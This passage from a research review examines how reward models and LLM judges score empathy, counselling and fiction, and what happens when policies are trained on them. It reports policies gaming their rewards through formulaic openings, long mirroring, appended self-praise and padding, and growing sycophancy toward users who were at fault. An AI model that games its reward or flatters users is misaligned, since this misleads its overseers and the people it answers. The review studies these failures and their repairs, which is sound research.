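Part of this gain may be specific to the benchmark. The same team defined the seven abilities, used them in the instructions for ranking the training replies, and tested RoleRM on them. Some training conversations came from different portions of the same datasets as the test conversations. Some training pairs also matched a human-written reply with a generated one, so RoleRM could have learned to tell the two kinds apart. Xia and colleagues suspected a similar shortcut in their first story reward model. Testing RoleRM on another team's role-play comparisons would help show how much of the gain is specific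 to this benchmark.

RoleRM remained weakest on role consistency and multi-turn coherence, where it was right on about 81% of pairs, compared with 91% for the other abilities. These two abilities rely most on checking a reply against the profile and the earlier conversation, so contextual fidelity seems harder to learn than the rest, even with specialised data.

### Support judged by people and by language models

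*HEART* (2026) provides strong evidence that automatic judges respond to more than surface features. It uses 280 conversations from ESConv, a collection in which one crowdworker plays a person in difficulty and another plays a supporter, and another 20 in which a language model rewrote the person's messages to be hostile. For each conversation, three people and 16 language models wrote the supporter's next reply in one to three sentences.

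Human raters compared the replies in pairs without knowing who had written them. LLM judges from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families also compared them, using a rubric with five dimensions:

- *Human alignment*: the reply sounds like something a thoughtful person might say.
- *Empathic responsiveness*: it acknowledges and validates the person's feelings without judging or minimising them.
- *Attunement*: it follows the specific details and emotional signals in the conversation instead of giving generic reassurance.
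- *Resonance*: it moves the conversation forward, for instance with a relevant question or a concrete next step.
- *Task-following*: it stays within a supporter's role and addresses what the person wants.

Empathic responsiveness is the closest of these to expressed empathy. Attunement and resonance are closer to fitting empathy.

Across 1,125 comparisons, the LLM judges agreed with people 78.7% of the time, and people agreed with one another 79.5% of the time. The three-sentence limit makes it unlikely that a preference for length explains much of this agreement. When raters compared a human reply with a model's, they chose the model's in 46.8% of cases and the human's in 35.8%, and the rest were ties. A judge that favours fluent, warm replies therefore often agrees with people.

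Raters and judges also gave similar reasons for their choices. Raters explained theirs in their own words, and judges used the terms of the rubric. The researchers coded both sets of explanations for themes such as naming the feeling, asking for a concrete detail or sounding natural, and adjusted for length and position. When raters and judges preferred the same reply, their explanations matched on 68% of the themes, counting a match when both mentioned a theme or neither did.

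The researchers see the 68% match as substantial overlap, but it includes cases where neither people nor judges mentioned a theme. If people and judges each mentioned a given theme in 20% of their explanations, independently of each other, they would still match 68% of the time, because 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. If each mentioned it half the time, they would match 50% of the time by chance. Without knowing how common the themes were, it's hard to tell how far 68% exceeds chance. The researchers also contradict themselves on whether the human raters saw the rubric. They write in the main text that the raters did not, but in a caption they describe the raters as using it. If the raters did see it, similar reasons would be less surprising.

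The agreement rate is therefore stronger evidence than the overlap in reasons. But it concerns LLM judges with a detailed rubric, and *HEART* includes no scalar reward models.

### What the disagreements are about

Disagreements between people and judges were concentrated in ambiguous cases, where the five people who compared each pair had no clear consensus and the judges' verdicts on the dimensions were mixed. Agreement fell to 61.3% in these cases. Much of that fall would happen even with an excellent judge. If 60% of all potential raters prefer one reply, a panel of five will favour the other about 32% of the time, so a judge that always picked the more popular reply would match the panel only 68% of the time.

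When judges and people differed, the judges were more likely to favour warm replies that weren't specific to the conversation, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough." The researchers also found that judges weighted the five dimensions more evenly, while people seemed to put more weight on attunement and a helpful next step. They don't report how often either pattern occurred.

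The judges also agreed with one another more often than they agreed with people. If two judges each matched people on 78.7% of pairs and erred independently, they would agree with each other on about 66% of pairs. They actually agreed on 85.9%, so they must differ from people on many of the same pairs. Noise in the human choices could explain part of this, and so could a shared preference for general warmth.

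On the 20 hostile conversations, agreement fell only slightly, to 76%. Human supporters more often acknowledged the tension or set a boundary, while the language models tended to repeat reassurance and problem-solving. But the researchers had instructed the models to acknowledge feelings, which may partly explain the models' narrower range of responses.

Several of the study's researchers work at Hippocratic AI, which had a commercial interest in the ranking. Its own model, Polaris 4.0, came second. The raters were reading other people's conversations, so they could judge which replies sounded supportive but not which ones helped the person receiving them.

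### A long reassurance and a short question

Suppose a man tells a supporter that he and his brother share their mother's care, and that his brother has stopped answering his calls. He then writes, "Anyway, her hospital appointment's on Thursday and I can't get the day off."

One possible reply names an emotion, paraphrases his situation and reassures him: "It sounds like you're feeling really hurt and let down by your brother. You've been looking after your mum on your own, he isn't answering your calls, and now you can't get the day off for her appointment. That's so much for one person to carry, and it makes complete sense that you're overwhelmed. You're doing an amazing job, and you're not alone."

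Another is: "Could anyone else take her on Thursday?"

The table compares them on the dimensions in *HEART*.

| Dimension | Long reassurance | Short question |
|---|---|---|
| Human alignment | Warm, but close to a formula | Natural, if a little abrupt |
| Empathic responsiveness | Names and validates a feeling | Acknowledges no feeling |
| Attunement | Repeats his facts, but guesses that he is hurt | Follows his move to the problem of Thursday |
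| Resonance | Offers no next step | Asks a question that might solve the problem |
| Task-following | Stays in role, but leaves his problem alone | Stays in role and addresses his problem |

The long reply is clearly better on empathic responsiveness, and the short one on resonance. Judges could disagree about the other three dimensions. A judge might even prefer the long reply on human alignment, because the rubric's example of a high-scoring reply for human alignment begins "I hear you, and it sounds like you're feeling really stuck".

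A judge and a person could agree on the scores for every dimension and still choose different replies if they weight the dimensions differently. Suppose both score the long reply 4 points higher on empathic responsiveness, the short reply 1 point higher on attunement and 2 points higher on resonance, and the two replies equally on everything else. With equal weights, the long reply wins by 4 − 1 − 2 = 1 point. If attunement and resonance count double, the short reply wins by 2 points.

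Which reply is better also depends on the man's last message. If he had written "I feel like nobody cares whether I cope", the long reply would suit him much better, and asking about Thursday would seem like ignoring him. A scorer that measured only how caring each reply sounded would rate the long one higher in both cases.

### An empathy score that needs only the reply

*Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) measured empathy automatically, using a classifier trained on EPITOME, a scheme for labelling empathy in written replies to people seeking support. The classifier scores each reply from 0 to 2 for emotional warmth and, separately, for how well it conveys an understanding of the person's experience.

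The warmth score easily distinguished language models' replies to emotional messages from their replies to neutral ones. For three models, the average scores differed by 3.1 to 4.8 standard deviations. Jisun then replaced every message with the same placeholder, so that the classifier could read only the reply. The gap barely changed, at 3.1 to 4.5 standard deviations. At least for this contrast, the classifier could detect expressed empathy without access to the person's message.

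The understanding score did worse on a finer test. Jisun wrote 16 pairs of replies with the same warm opening and ending. In the middle, one reply named the person's particular experience, while the other gave a generic acknowledgement. The classifier favoured the specific reply in 11 of the 16 pairs, a result that chance could easily produce. The classifier may have some ability to tell the replies apart, but this small test did not demonstrate it.

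The main experiment tried to make language models write more empathetically by changing their internal activity. The method had three steps:

1. Take 100 exchanges with replies labelled high for warmth and 100 with replies labelled low, and record the model's internal representation of each.
2. Subtract the average for the low group from the average for the high group. The result is a direction associated with warmth.
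3. Add this direction to the model's internal representation while it writes new replies.

In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the warmth score by 0.29 points, about 26% of the gap between the model's ordinary replies to emotional and neutral messages. The gain was 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.05 in Gemma-2-9b. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect on the score in Qwen or Llama. GPT-4o, used as a judge, also detected a change in Qwen's replies across the full range of settings, but a second LLM judge did not. In Llama, the understanding score fell by 0.22 as the warmth score rose.

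Six volunteers then compared eight pairs of Qwen's replies from before and after the change. In their 48 judgements, they preferred the original reply 16 times and the changed reply 13 times, and found no difference 19 times. However, the volunteers also failed a calibration test. On pairs that Jisun had written to differ in warmth, they chose the warmer reply in only 23 of the 42 judgements where they expressed a preference, so Jisun treats the effect on human readers as unmeasured rather than zero. The experiment shows that an automatic empathy score can rise without any demonstrated change for readers, though a larger panel might find one.

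A separate test showed that length affected GPT-4o's scores. Jisun removed the direction associated with understanding from Gemma, which shortened its average reply from about 100 words to 66. GPT-4o's score for understanding fell by 0.40 on a seven-point scale, but after adjusting for length and prompt, the fall was only 0.13 and no longer statistically significant. Each extra word added about 0.0067 points. If that held for very short replies, the 56 extra words in the long reassurance in the example above would raise its score by almost 0.4 points relative to the short question.

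### Overall empathy and its parts

Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, compared automatic scores with users' own judgements of 672 conversations between people and chatbots. Before each conversation, participants stated how much empathy they wanted. Afterwards, they rated the empathy they had perceived on several dimensions, including affective, cognitive and contextual empathy.

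Shayegani and colleagues had GPT-4 classify the chatbots' messages as empathetic or not, then compared its classifications with the users' ratings. The classifications matched users' average ratings across the dimensions of empathy better than their ratings on any single dimension. The researchers conclude that language models have a general understanding of empathy but not a detailed grasp of its parts.

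This would fit with a scorer that rewards a generally caring tone, but a simpler explanation is that GPT-4 gave only one verdict on empathy, so it could not rate the dimensions separately. An average is also less noisy than its parts. If half the variation in each of seven ratings came from a shared overall impression and half from independent noise, a judge that detected the overall impression perfectly would correlate at 0.71 with each rating and 0.94 with their average. To test whether a judge can distinguish the dimensions, researchers would need to ask for a separate verdict on each one and check whether it matched the ratings for that dimension better than the ratings for the others.

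Shayegani and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict users' ratings of empathy. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with the actual ratings, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation. The researchers then used it to evaluate language models they had fine-tuned for different kinds of task, and reported that the gap between desired and perceived empathy shrank by about 73%. But the perceived empathy score after fine-tuning came from the reward model, not from new users, so it doesn't establish that people would notice the improvement.

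### When warmth and detail are what people want

A preference for a warm reply is often correct. Users in the same study wanted much more empathy when dealing with personal problems or distressing situations than when learning a skill or thinking through a work assignment. They often complained that the chatbot offered solutions before acknowledging how they felt. For these users, a reward model that always preferred the short practical question would also be wrong, so some proposed fixes adjust the reward to the user's needs.

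Expressive detail can be appropriate. Ding and colleagues told their annotators to value vivid replies, and someone who starts a role-play usually wants them. A paraphrase can also be useful if it gives a person the chance to correct a misunderstanding. The man might reply, for example, that he isn't hurt, only worried about Thursday.

But users in Shayegani and colleagues' study also complained about repetitive responses and overly formal or generic language. Some of them took the repetition as a sign that the chatbot hadn't understood how they felt at that moment. An acknowledgement that helps in the first reply may therefore sound hollow by the fifth, even if a scorer that rates each reply separately gives it the same high score every time.

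## What happens when a model is trained on these scores

During training, a policy keeps writing new text and changes in response to the scores, whereas the comparisons so far used replies and stories that had already been written. To study this process, Baldo and colleagues, most of whom work at the health-technology company Sword Health, trained one policy to reply as a counsellor and another to write short stories. They tested both on separate benchmarks as training went on.

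### A counsellor and a story writer

Both policies started from Alibaba's language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The counselling policy had already received extra training in clinically appropriate replies. At each of 200 steps, the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 32 prompts.

| | Counselling | Fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10,000 samples from private, anonymised conversations | 12,414 story prompts from LitBench |
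| Reward model | Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences from clinical psychologists' annotations | LitBench's Bradley-Terry model, trained on Reddit votes |
| Benchmark | MindEval | EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 |

MindEval tests a counsellor in simulated conversations of ten turns. A language model plays a patient with a set profile, and a judge scores the conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. EQ-Bench asks for 96 stories, and a judge scores each on 22 criteria, which combine into a score out of 100. Baldo and colleagues used GLM 5.2, a general language model, as the patient and as the judge on both benchmarks. If a benchmark score falls while the reward keeps rising, they treat that as the sign of reward hacking.

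When the models were trained on the reward models alone, the reward rose throughout, but both models ended below their best scores. The counselling policy improved at first and reached 3.69 on MindEval, but ended at 3.37. The story writer fell from 58.9 to 54.8. Measuring from the best score exaggerates the fall a little, because that score is the highest of several noisy measurements. However, the averages over the last 50 steps, 3.39 and 56.0, were also clearly lower than the best scores. Each figure comes from a single training run.

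The counselling reward model predicted 78.5% of the preferences in its test set, about the same accuracy as the LitBench model on Reddit votes, so it was not obviously a poor model.

About half of the fall on MindEval came from one of its five criteria, which covers whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. The judge's average score on that criterion dropped from 3.29 to 2.52. Its score for therapeutic relationship and alliance, the criterion closest to emotional fidelity, fell less, from 3.76 to 3.51.

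### "Okay" and "galactic"

The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of the fiction run, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also appeared in the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning passages that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

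By the earlier formula for full optimisation, a small bonus could cause a change like this. If 1% of replies opened with "Okay" before training, a rise to 60% would multiply the odds by about 150, which requires a bonus of about five times β. With β = 0.1, the bonus is half a point, which corresponds to raters choosing the "Okay" reply 62% of the time. Baldo and colleagues used a different form of restraint, so this calculation shows only the scale of the effect.

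They also had GLM 5.2 look for flaws in high-scoring responses during a second pair of training runs, described below. It found 20 habits in counselling and 15 in fiction. The table lists some that concern fidelity.

| Task | Habit | What the response does |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Long mirroring | Restates the patient's words for three or more sentences before asking anything |
| Counselling | Unasked explanation | Explains the science behind an exercise when the patient didn't ask |
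| Counselling | Credited insight | Tells patients they have realised something or made progress before they have agreed |
| Counselling | Shift to the future | Plans for tomorrow when the patient is talking about now |
| Fiction | Sentimental epilogue | Continues for several paragraphs after the ending, repeating its emotions |
| Fiction | Dialogue as lecture | Has characters deliver abstract speeches that no real person would make |
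| Fiction | Sudden conversion | Has an opponent give in after a short speech, often in tears |

After the counselling policy was trained on the reward model alone, over 90% of its replies showed at least one of the 20 habits. The average reply showed more than four, almost three times as many as at the start of training, so the starting model must already have had some of them.

Several of the habits produce the appearance of feeling without a basis for it. Long mirroring expresses empathy whether or not it fits. Crediting patients with an insight attributes to them a state of mind they haven't described. The sudden conversion moves a character to tears that nothing earlier in the story explains.

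None of the 35 habits is excessive sensory or scenic description. The closest are metaphors that pad out a counsellor's question and stories that build a whole society as an allegory for one emotion. The reward models may not have favoured descriptive prose, or GLM 5.2 may not have classed it as a flaw. The prompt also gave GLM 5.2 excessive length, stacked questions and formulaic openings as typical examples, so the list partly reflects what the researchers already suspected.

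### A reply about ice cream

One of the published examples plainly fails at contextual fidelity. A counsellor asks what made the patient smile that day. The patient credits their wife, saying the couple met after her dentist's appointment and had delicious ice cream.

The policy trained on the reward model alone calls this a lovely image and praises the way the patient framed it. It describes the outing as a fond memory, asks what the wife was like on "that first date", and offers to talk about family or something else instead. The policy trained with penalties also says the outing sounds lovely. It mentions the appointment and the ice cream, then asks whether the place was special or the visit spontaneous.

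The first reply misreads "met" and turns an outing from the same day into the couple's first date. Its tone is warm, and someone who saw only the reply would have no reason to think it was wrong. The second reply also repeats the patient's details and suggests two possible answers, but it responds to what happened.

None of the 20 counselling penalties covers misreading what a patient said. They could penalise the first reply's extra question and its menu of topics, but not the invented first date. The second policy may have read the message correctly for reasons unrelated to the penalties. The researchers print only four such pairs, so the example doesn't show how often either policy made this kind of mistake. The other pairs mainly show a difference in length. For example, when a patient wrote "Kinda took over" about a burst of irritation, the first policy replied with about 210 words and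 the second with about 30.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues call their method Dynalize. It keeps the reward model but subtracts points for bad habits as they appear:

1. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent responses with their scores. Labels show which of them scored above their group's average.
2. It describes flaws that the high-scoring responses share. A flaw must appear in responses to at least two different prompts.
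3. A second check discards any flaw that an existing penalty already covers, and at most one new penalty joins the list.
4. A smaller language model checks every new response against the whole list.
5. A penalty leaves the list once no response in a batch triggers it.

The policy then trains on

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

In the case of the man who couldn't get Thursday off for his mother's appointment, a reward model might score the long reassurance 0.8 points above the short question, "Could anyone else take her on Thursday?" If the judge finds two penalised habits in the long reply, the reply loses a full point and the short question leads by 0.2. With only one penalty, the long reply would still lead.

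Most of these penalties deduct the same amount in every conversation. A response loses half a point for long mirroring even when a distressed person would benefit from it. Some descriptions include a condition, such as that the patient did not request an explanation, which the judge can check because it also reads the conversation.

| Training | Best benchmark score | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
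|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Fiction, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Fiction, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With penalties, both policies' scores fell only slightly later in training and ended above the best score reached by training on the reward model alone. The average counselling reply showed fewer than two of the 20 habits. The use of "Okay" at first spread just as it had without penalties, then declined once a penalty covered it, so the method corrects a habit only after the policy has acquired it.

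The gain in therapeutic relationship and alliance is less impressive. Scores averaged 3.79 at the end of training with penalties and 3.51 without them, but the policy trained on the reward model alone had scored 3.76 at its best checkpoint, so stopping early would have achieved nearly the same result. The policy trained with penalties had a larger advantage over that checkpoint in natural, unformulaic language, scoring 3.66 against 3.29.

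The last column of the table shows how much the penalties reduced the reward. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 0.08 in counselling corresponds to a prediction that psychologists would favour the policy trained without penalties only 52% of the time. The gap of 1.26 in fiction corresponds to 78%. LitBench's reward model and the benchmark's judge therefore differ sharply on which policy writes better stories. No human readers compared the two sets of stories, but the crowdworkers agreed only weakly with LitBench's reward model on other machine-written stories, which is some reason to doubt its scores here.

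### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

In the main experiment, the policy wrote one reply to an existing conversation, so the reward model could not detect that the last five replies had also opened with "Okay". Baldo and colleagues therefore repeated the counselling experiment with up to four replies per conversation. A language model played the patient, and the policy's reward was the average score of its replies.

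The benchmark score still rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and penalties again prevented most of the decline. Some of the 13 penalties from this run repeat earlier ones. Others relate more closely to fidelity, including penalties for praising the patient without reason, opening with reassurance before changing the subject, and adding content that doesn't follow from the patient's last message.

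The researchers also tried to correct the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs from responses produced during training. Each preferred response triggered no penalties and had scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, while each rejected response triggered at least one penalty. They trained a new reward model on these pairs plus the original set of roughly 30,000 samples, then used it to train a new policy. The reward model's accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the policy's benchmark score again rose and then fell.

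Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy is likely to find new weaknesses after developers correct the old ones. They describe the new run's habits as mostly different, but the published lists only partly support this. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears in both lists under the same name, and at least five other entries in the new list closely resemble earlier ones, including long restatements and unrequested explanations. Retraining may not have removed the original preferences as fully as the researchers suggest.

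The choice of pairs could help explain this. Every preferred response had to score highly under the original reward model, so the new model may also have learned the original's remaining biases from these pairs. The new habits also include replies as short as "Night." and brief, generic sign-offs, which are the opposite of the old habits. These could result from training against long replies, though Baldo and colleagues did not test this.

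### Who decided what counts as quality

In the counselling experiment, GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patient and judged the conversations. A policy could therefore score well by avoiding what GLM 5.2 penalises, without being any better for patients. To test this, the researchers had two other language models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, score the same conversations. Both also scored the policy trained with penalties higher, by 0.46 and 0.64 points at the end, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2, so the result doesn't depend on using GLM 5.2 as the judge. The fiction scores were not checked with other judges.

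Three similar judges can still share a preference that people don't have. *MindEval* (2025) reports that its own judge ordered pairs of systems the same way as the average psychologist about 67% of the time, compared with 59–68% for individual psychologists. By that measure, the judge was about as good as a psychologist, but psychologists often disagree. Averaging over 50 patients reduces random errors but not a shared preference. The figures are also for a different judge from the ones Baldo and colleagues used, and three of their team helped create the benchmark.

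No patient, psychologist or reader compared the trained policies. A blind comparison by psychologists would have been the most direct test, especially since the reward was based on psychologists' preferences. Outsiders can't repeat the counselling part of the study, because the conversations are private and the reward model is proprietary, but they can repeat the fiction part, which uses public prompts and a public reward model.

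### Length, self-praise and a planted bias

Policies also exploited their reward models in earlier experiments on creative writing. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), training on a scalar reward model raised the average response length to 1,872, from 1,251 for a version trained only on example texts. Almost half of the increase came from explanation or praise of the response appended to the writing, which grew from 125 to 417.

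*RLMR* (2025) also found that training on a writing reward model alone made responses excessively long, averaging more than 1,400 tokens. The resulting policy had the highest writing reward of those compared, but it followed instructions poorly. A policy that ignores a request for a short, restrained scene also loses contextual fidelity.

Responses do not always get longer, however. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, trained two models on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and conversation. With three scalar reward models, the change in average length ranged from a 41% decrease to a 12% increase. With GPT-5 as the judge, average length grew by about a third or more in both models. The effect therefore depends on the scorer and the task. Most of these tasks also had little room for ornate or sentimental prose.

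The reward model's biases were unknown beforehand in all these experiments, but *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more controlled test in which researchers gave a judge a known bias. When the judge favoured certain words or self-praise, the policy began to exploit the bias partway through training. The biased reward then kept climbing while an unbiased reward levelled off or fell. In two other settings the policy did not exploit the bias, and the researchers suspect this was because it rarely produced the favoured behaviour to begin with. That explanation fits the earlier result that optimisation cannot amplify a feature the starting model never shows.

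### When the benchmark rises too

Not every training run ends in decline. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write very long texts, combining a Bradley-Terry reward model's score for writing quality with rewards for suitable length and for correct structure without repetition. The writing reward and the score on a separate writing benchmark rose together. But the benchmark's judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which was also the base for the writing reward model. If the two share a bias, the trained model could raise both scores by exploiting it.

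*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes a case closer to counselling. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for empathy raised its score on CounselBench, a counselling benchmark, from 3.59 to 3.92. An LLM judge scored how well the model's analysis captured the user's point of view, how warmly it expressed itself, and whether the response met the user's unspoken need.

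The researchers combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which drops sharply when any one of them is low. With scores of 0.9 for understanding, 0.9 for warmth and 0.2 for meeting the need, the ordinary average is 0.67 but the harmonic mean is only 0.42, so a warm reply that misses what the person needs scores much lower. The harmonic mean may be one reason for the improvement, but the result compares the model before training with only one trained version, so it can't show whether the score had already peaked. The reward also included terms for length and general quality, and the training did not correct the model's sycophancy.

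### Over-affirming replies in everyday dialogue

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small language model to predict the next line of an everyday conversation. An LLM judge, rather than a trained reward model, compared each prediction with the line a person had written. It gave points for similar meaning and for including all the relevant information.

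The judge's scores rose steadily, but the policy learned to write long, over-accommodating turns. It kept affirming what the other speaker had said, asked needless questions and sometimes repeated recent lines word for word. Some attempts used brackets to offer several possible replies at once. The researchers filtered out some of these tricks and tried adding a reward for suitable length, but new tricks appeared.

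Two annotators then compared the policy's lines with the real ones, without knowing which was which. They never preferred the policy's lines, whereas the model had won 36.5% of such comparisons before training. Another copy of the model, trained directly on the real lines, won 47.25%. The comparison used only 100 conversations and two annotators, so small differences are uncertain, but the fall from 36.5% to zero is large.

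Gandhi and colleagues also report that the judge-trained policies gave the real lines a lower probability. This is weaker evidence, because reinforcement learning concentrates a policy's probability on fewer replies. Even a policy that almost always produced one excellent reply would give a low probability to what a particular person actually said.

The researchers originally wanted the judge to score intention and style as well. But on 50 annotated examples, even Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated with human scores at only 0.34 and 0.35 for these qualities, compared with over 0.5 for meaning and completeness. They therefore dropped intention and style from the reward. This made the reward more reliable but left it without any direct measure of whether a line suited the speaker. Rewarding completeness may also have encouraged padding, since a longer reply is more likely to include the expected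 information.

The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5 than on the 3-billion-parameter judge used in training. The researchers did not train a policy against the stronger judge, so it's unclear whether such a policy would have found different ways to exploit it.

### Training on how users feel

Some developers reward the user's emotional reaction instead of the wording of the reply. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied one such system, in which a language model plays a user and reports how the user feels at the end of the conversation. They varied the share of simulated users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong.

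The researchers tested the policies on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute and readers vote on the answer. Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. That figure rose by about three percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training. It did not change when there were no such users.

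After training, the policy endorsed both at-fault and not-at-fault posters more often, but it didn't become worse at telling them apart. If endorsement of at-fault posters rose from 34% to 50% with no change in the policy's ability to distinguish the two groups, a standard signal-detection model predicts that endorsement of not-at-fault posters would rise from 61% before training to about 75%. Asking for honesty didn't measurably reduce the increase. Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 when they made no request.

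This loss of fidelity to what the user asked for came from satisfying what other users wanted. The policy usually had no way to identify which users wanted validation, so it became more approving towards everyone. A bonus for a caring tone or descriptive detail could similarly make those features more common in replies to all users, although Zhang and colleagues measured only endorsement. Two annotators checked 150 replies and largely agreed with the automatic labels, so the endorsement result has firmer support than a judge's score alone would provide. But the training users were simulated, and real people may react differently.

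A general test of empathy would not have revealed the change. On EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, the starting model scored 50.3 and fifteen trained versions scored between 48 and 58. Their scores did not rise or fall with the share of validation-seeking users.

### A claim about flatter summaries

All these policies gained reward by adding explanation, affirmation or approval. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*, describe the opposite problem: summaries that lose the emotion of the original text. They trained language models with RLHF to summarise Reddit posts and news articles in eight languages, and measured how much sentiment varied within each text. In English, the variation fell from 0.72 in the originals to 0.54 in the summaries.

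Krasitskii and colleagues attribute 62% of the suppression of emotional words to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and only 28% to the reward. They report that variation in sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.44 as they quadrupled the strength of the penalty. If they are right, the emotion disappears mainly because training restrains the policy too much, and a better reward model would do little to restore it.

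That result conflicts with the researchers' own comparison, in which the starting model preserved sentiment better than the RLHF version did, with a variation of 0.210 against 0.121. A stronger penalty keeps the trained model closer to the starting model, so it should have preserved more emotion. The researchers also don't explain why both figures are far below the 0.40 to 0.58 they report elsewhere for RLHF summaries.

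The comparison with the originals also has problems. Even a faithful summary has fewer sentences, so its sentiment has less room to vary. The researchers kept only texts with clearly positive or negative sentiment, and summaries of texts chosen this way will tend to look more neutral. They also used machine translation for the other languages, which can weaken emotional wording before any training.

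The study therefore doesn't show that the penalty causes emotional loss. A fairer test would use texts originally written in each language and have people compare the emotion in summaries of equal length from the model before and after RLHF.

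## Repairs, and whether one bias replaces another

A repair can also serve as an experiment. If a reward model's scores match human judgments more often once developers remove a feature's influence, that feature was causing some of its mistakes. Baldo and colleagues' penalties and retraining on counterfactual pairs were two such attempts. Most of the repairs below instead edit a finished reward model or reweight its training data. They mainly target length and formatting, and none targets descriptive detail.

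Several teams tested their repairs on RM-Bench. As Wang and colleagues explain, the benchmark has every right and wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives three levels:

- *Easy*: the right answer has the richer style.
- *Normal*: both answers have the same style.
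- *Hard*: the wrong answer has the richer style.

A reward model that is unaffected by style should score about the same on Easy, Normal and Hard. One that favours rich style does best on Easy and worst on Hard. A successful repair should therefore bring the Easy and Hard scores together without lowering the Normal score. If the Hard score rises above the Easy score, the reward model has started to favour the plainer answer.

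### Suppressing formatting features

Language models represent each token as a long list of numbers, and each number usually contributes to many concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder translates this list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero, then translates it back. Its training minimises

error in the reconstruction + λ × total size of the entries

The second term keeps most entries at zero, so each remaining entry, or feature, tends to correspond to something a person can name. For example, in one of the autoencoders Sun and colleagues used, a feature became active at the double asterisks that mark bold text.

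Their method, SteerRM, needs no retraining:

1. GPT-4.1 mini writes 500 responses with Markdown, then removes the markup without changing the words.
2. For each feature, the researchers measure how much more active it is in the Markdown version. They keep the ten features with the largest and most consistent differences.
3. Whenever the reward model scores a response, they set those ten features to zero, translate the list back and let the model continue from there.

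Across six scalar reward models, Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average, while Easy fell by 5.1 and Normal by 1.0. The average gap between Easy and Hard shrank from about 42 points to 30. Length probably explains some of the remaining gap, since RM-Bench also varies it and SteerRM did not target it.

Sun and colleagues compared this with a cruder edit that subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain responses from the model's internal activity. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%. They conclude that effective repair requires a sparse autoencoder, but the comparison doesn't establish this. The crude edit subtracts the same amount from every response, even one without Markdown, which could push plain responses far from anything the model saw in training. A fairer comparison would use an edit that removed only as much of this difference as each response contained.

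SteerRM can also overcorrect. When the researchers found features in one Skywork model and suppressed them in another reward model, Tulu, Tulu's Hard score rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but its Easy score fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and its Normal score from 73.8% to 63.4%. Tulu apparently used some of those features to judge quality.

A small test used politeness, which is closer to a caring tone. Adding polite phrases to the worse responses lowered one Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and SteerRM raised it to 66.0%. With SteerRM, the phrases no longer inflated the worse responses' scores, but the test did not include cases where politeness helped make a response better.

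### Holding selected neurons constant

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, work with individual neurons instead of learned features. Their method, CIRM, covers length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words a response has in common with the prompt. They find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each attribute across 500 examples, then fix those neurons at their median values whenever the model scores a response.

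A response affects its score both through these neurons and through the rest of the network. If the neurons have the same values for both responses, any remaining difference in score must come from the rest of the network. However, the researchers choose neurons by correlation, so holding a neuron constant because it correlates with length may also remove information about content.

CIRM avoided the usual loss on Easy pairs, but it changed little else. In GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 45.7% to 47.6%. In the larger FsfairX, that accuracy fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. The method altered 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and under 0.1% in FsfairX, which may explain part of the difference.

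Shinoda and colleagues also used the edited reward models to label responses for training two language models. The language models' win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, rose in most cases. GPT-4 Turbo judged that test, and the researchers acknowledge that such judges may share the biases the edits are meant to remove.

### Reweighting the training data

Wang and colleagues leave the finished reward model alone and change how much each training comparison counts. Their method, *patterning*, has three steps:

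1. Train a reward model and sample many slightly altered versions of it.
2. For each training pair, check whether the versions that fit it better also do better on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. This gives an estimate of how an increase in the pair's weight would affect each level.
3. Calculate weights that should make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, then train again.

When a pair's weight comes out negative, the researchers swap the preferred and rejected responses. This reversed the recorded preference in about 5.3% of 74,508 pairs, or almost 4,000.

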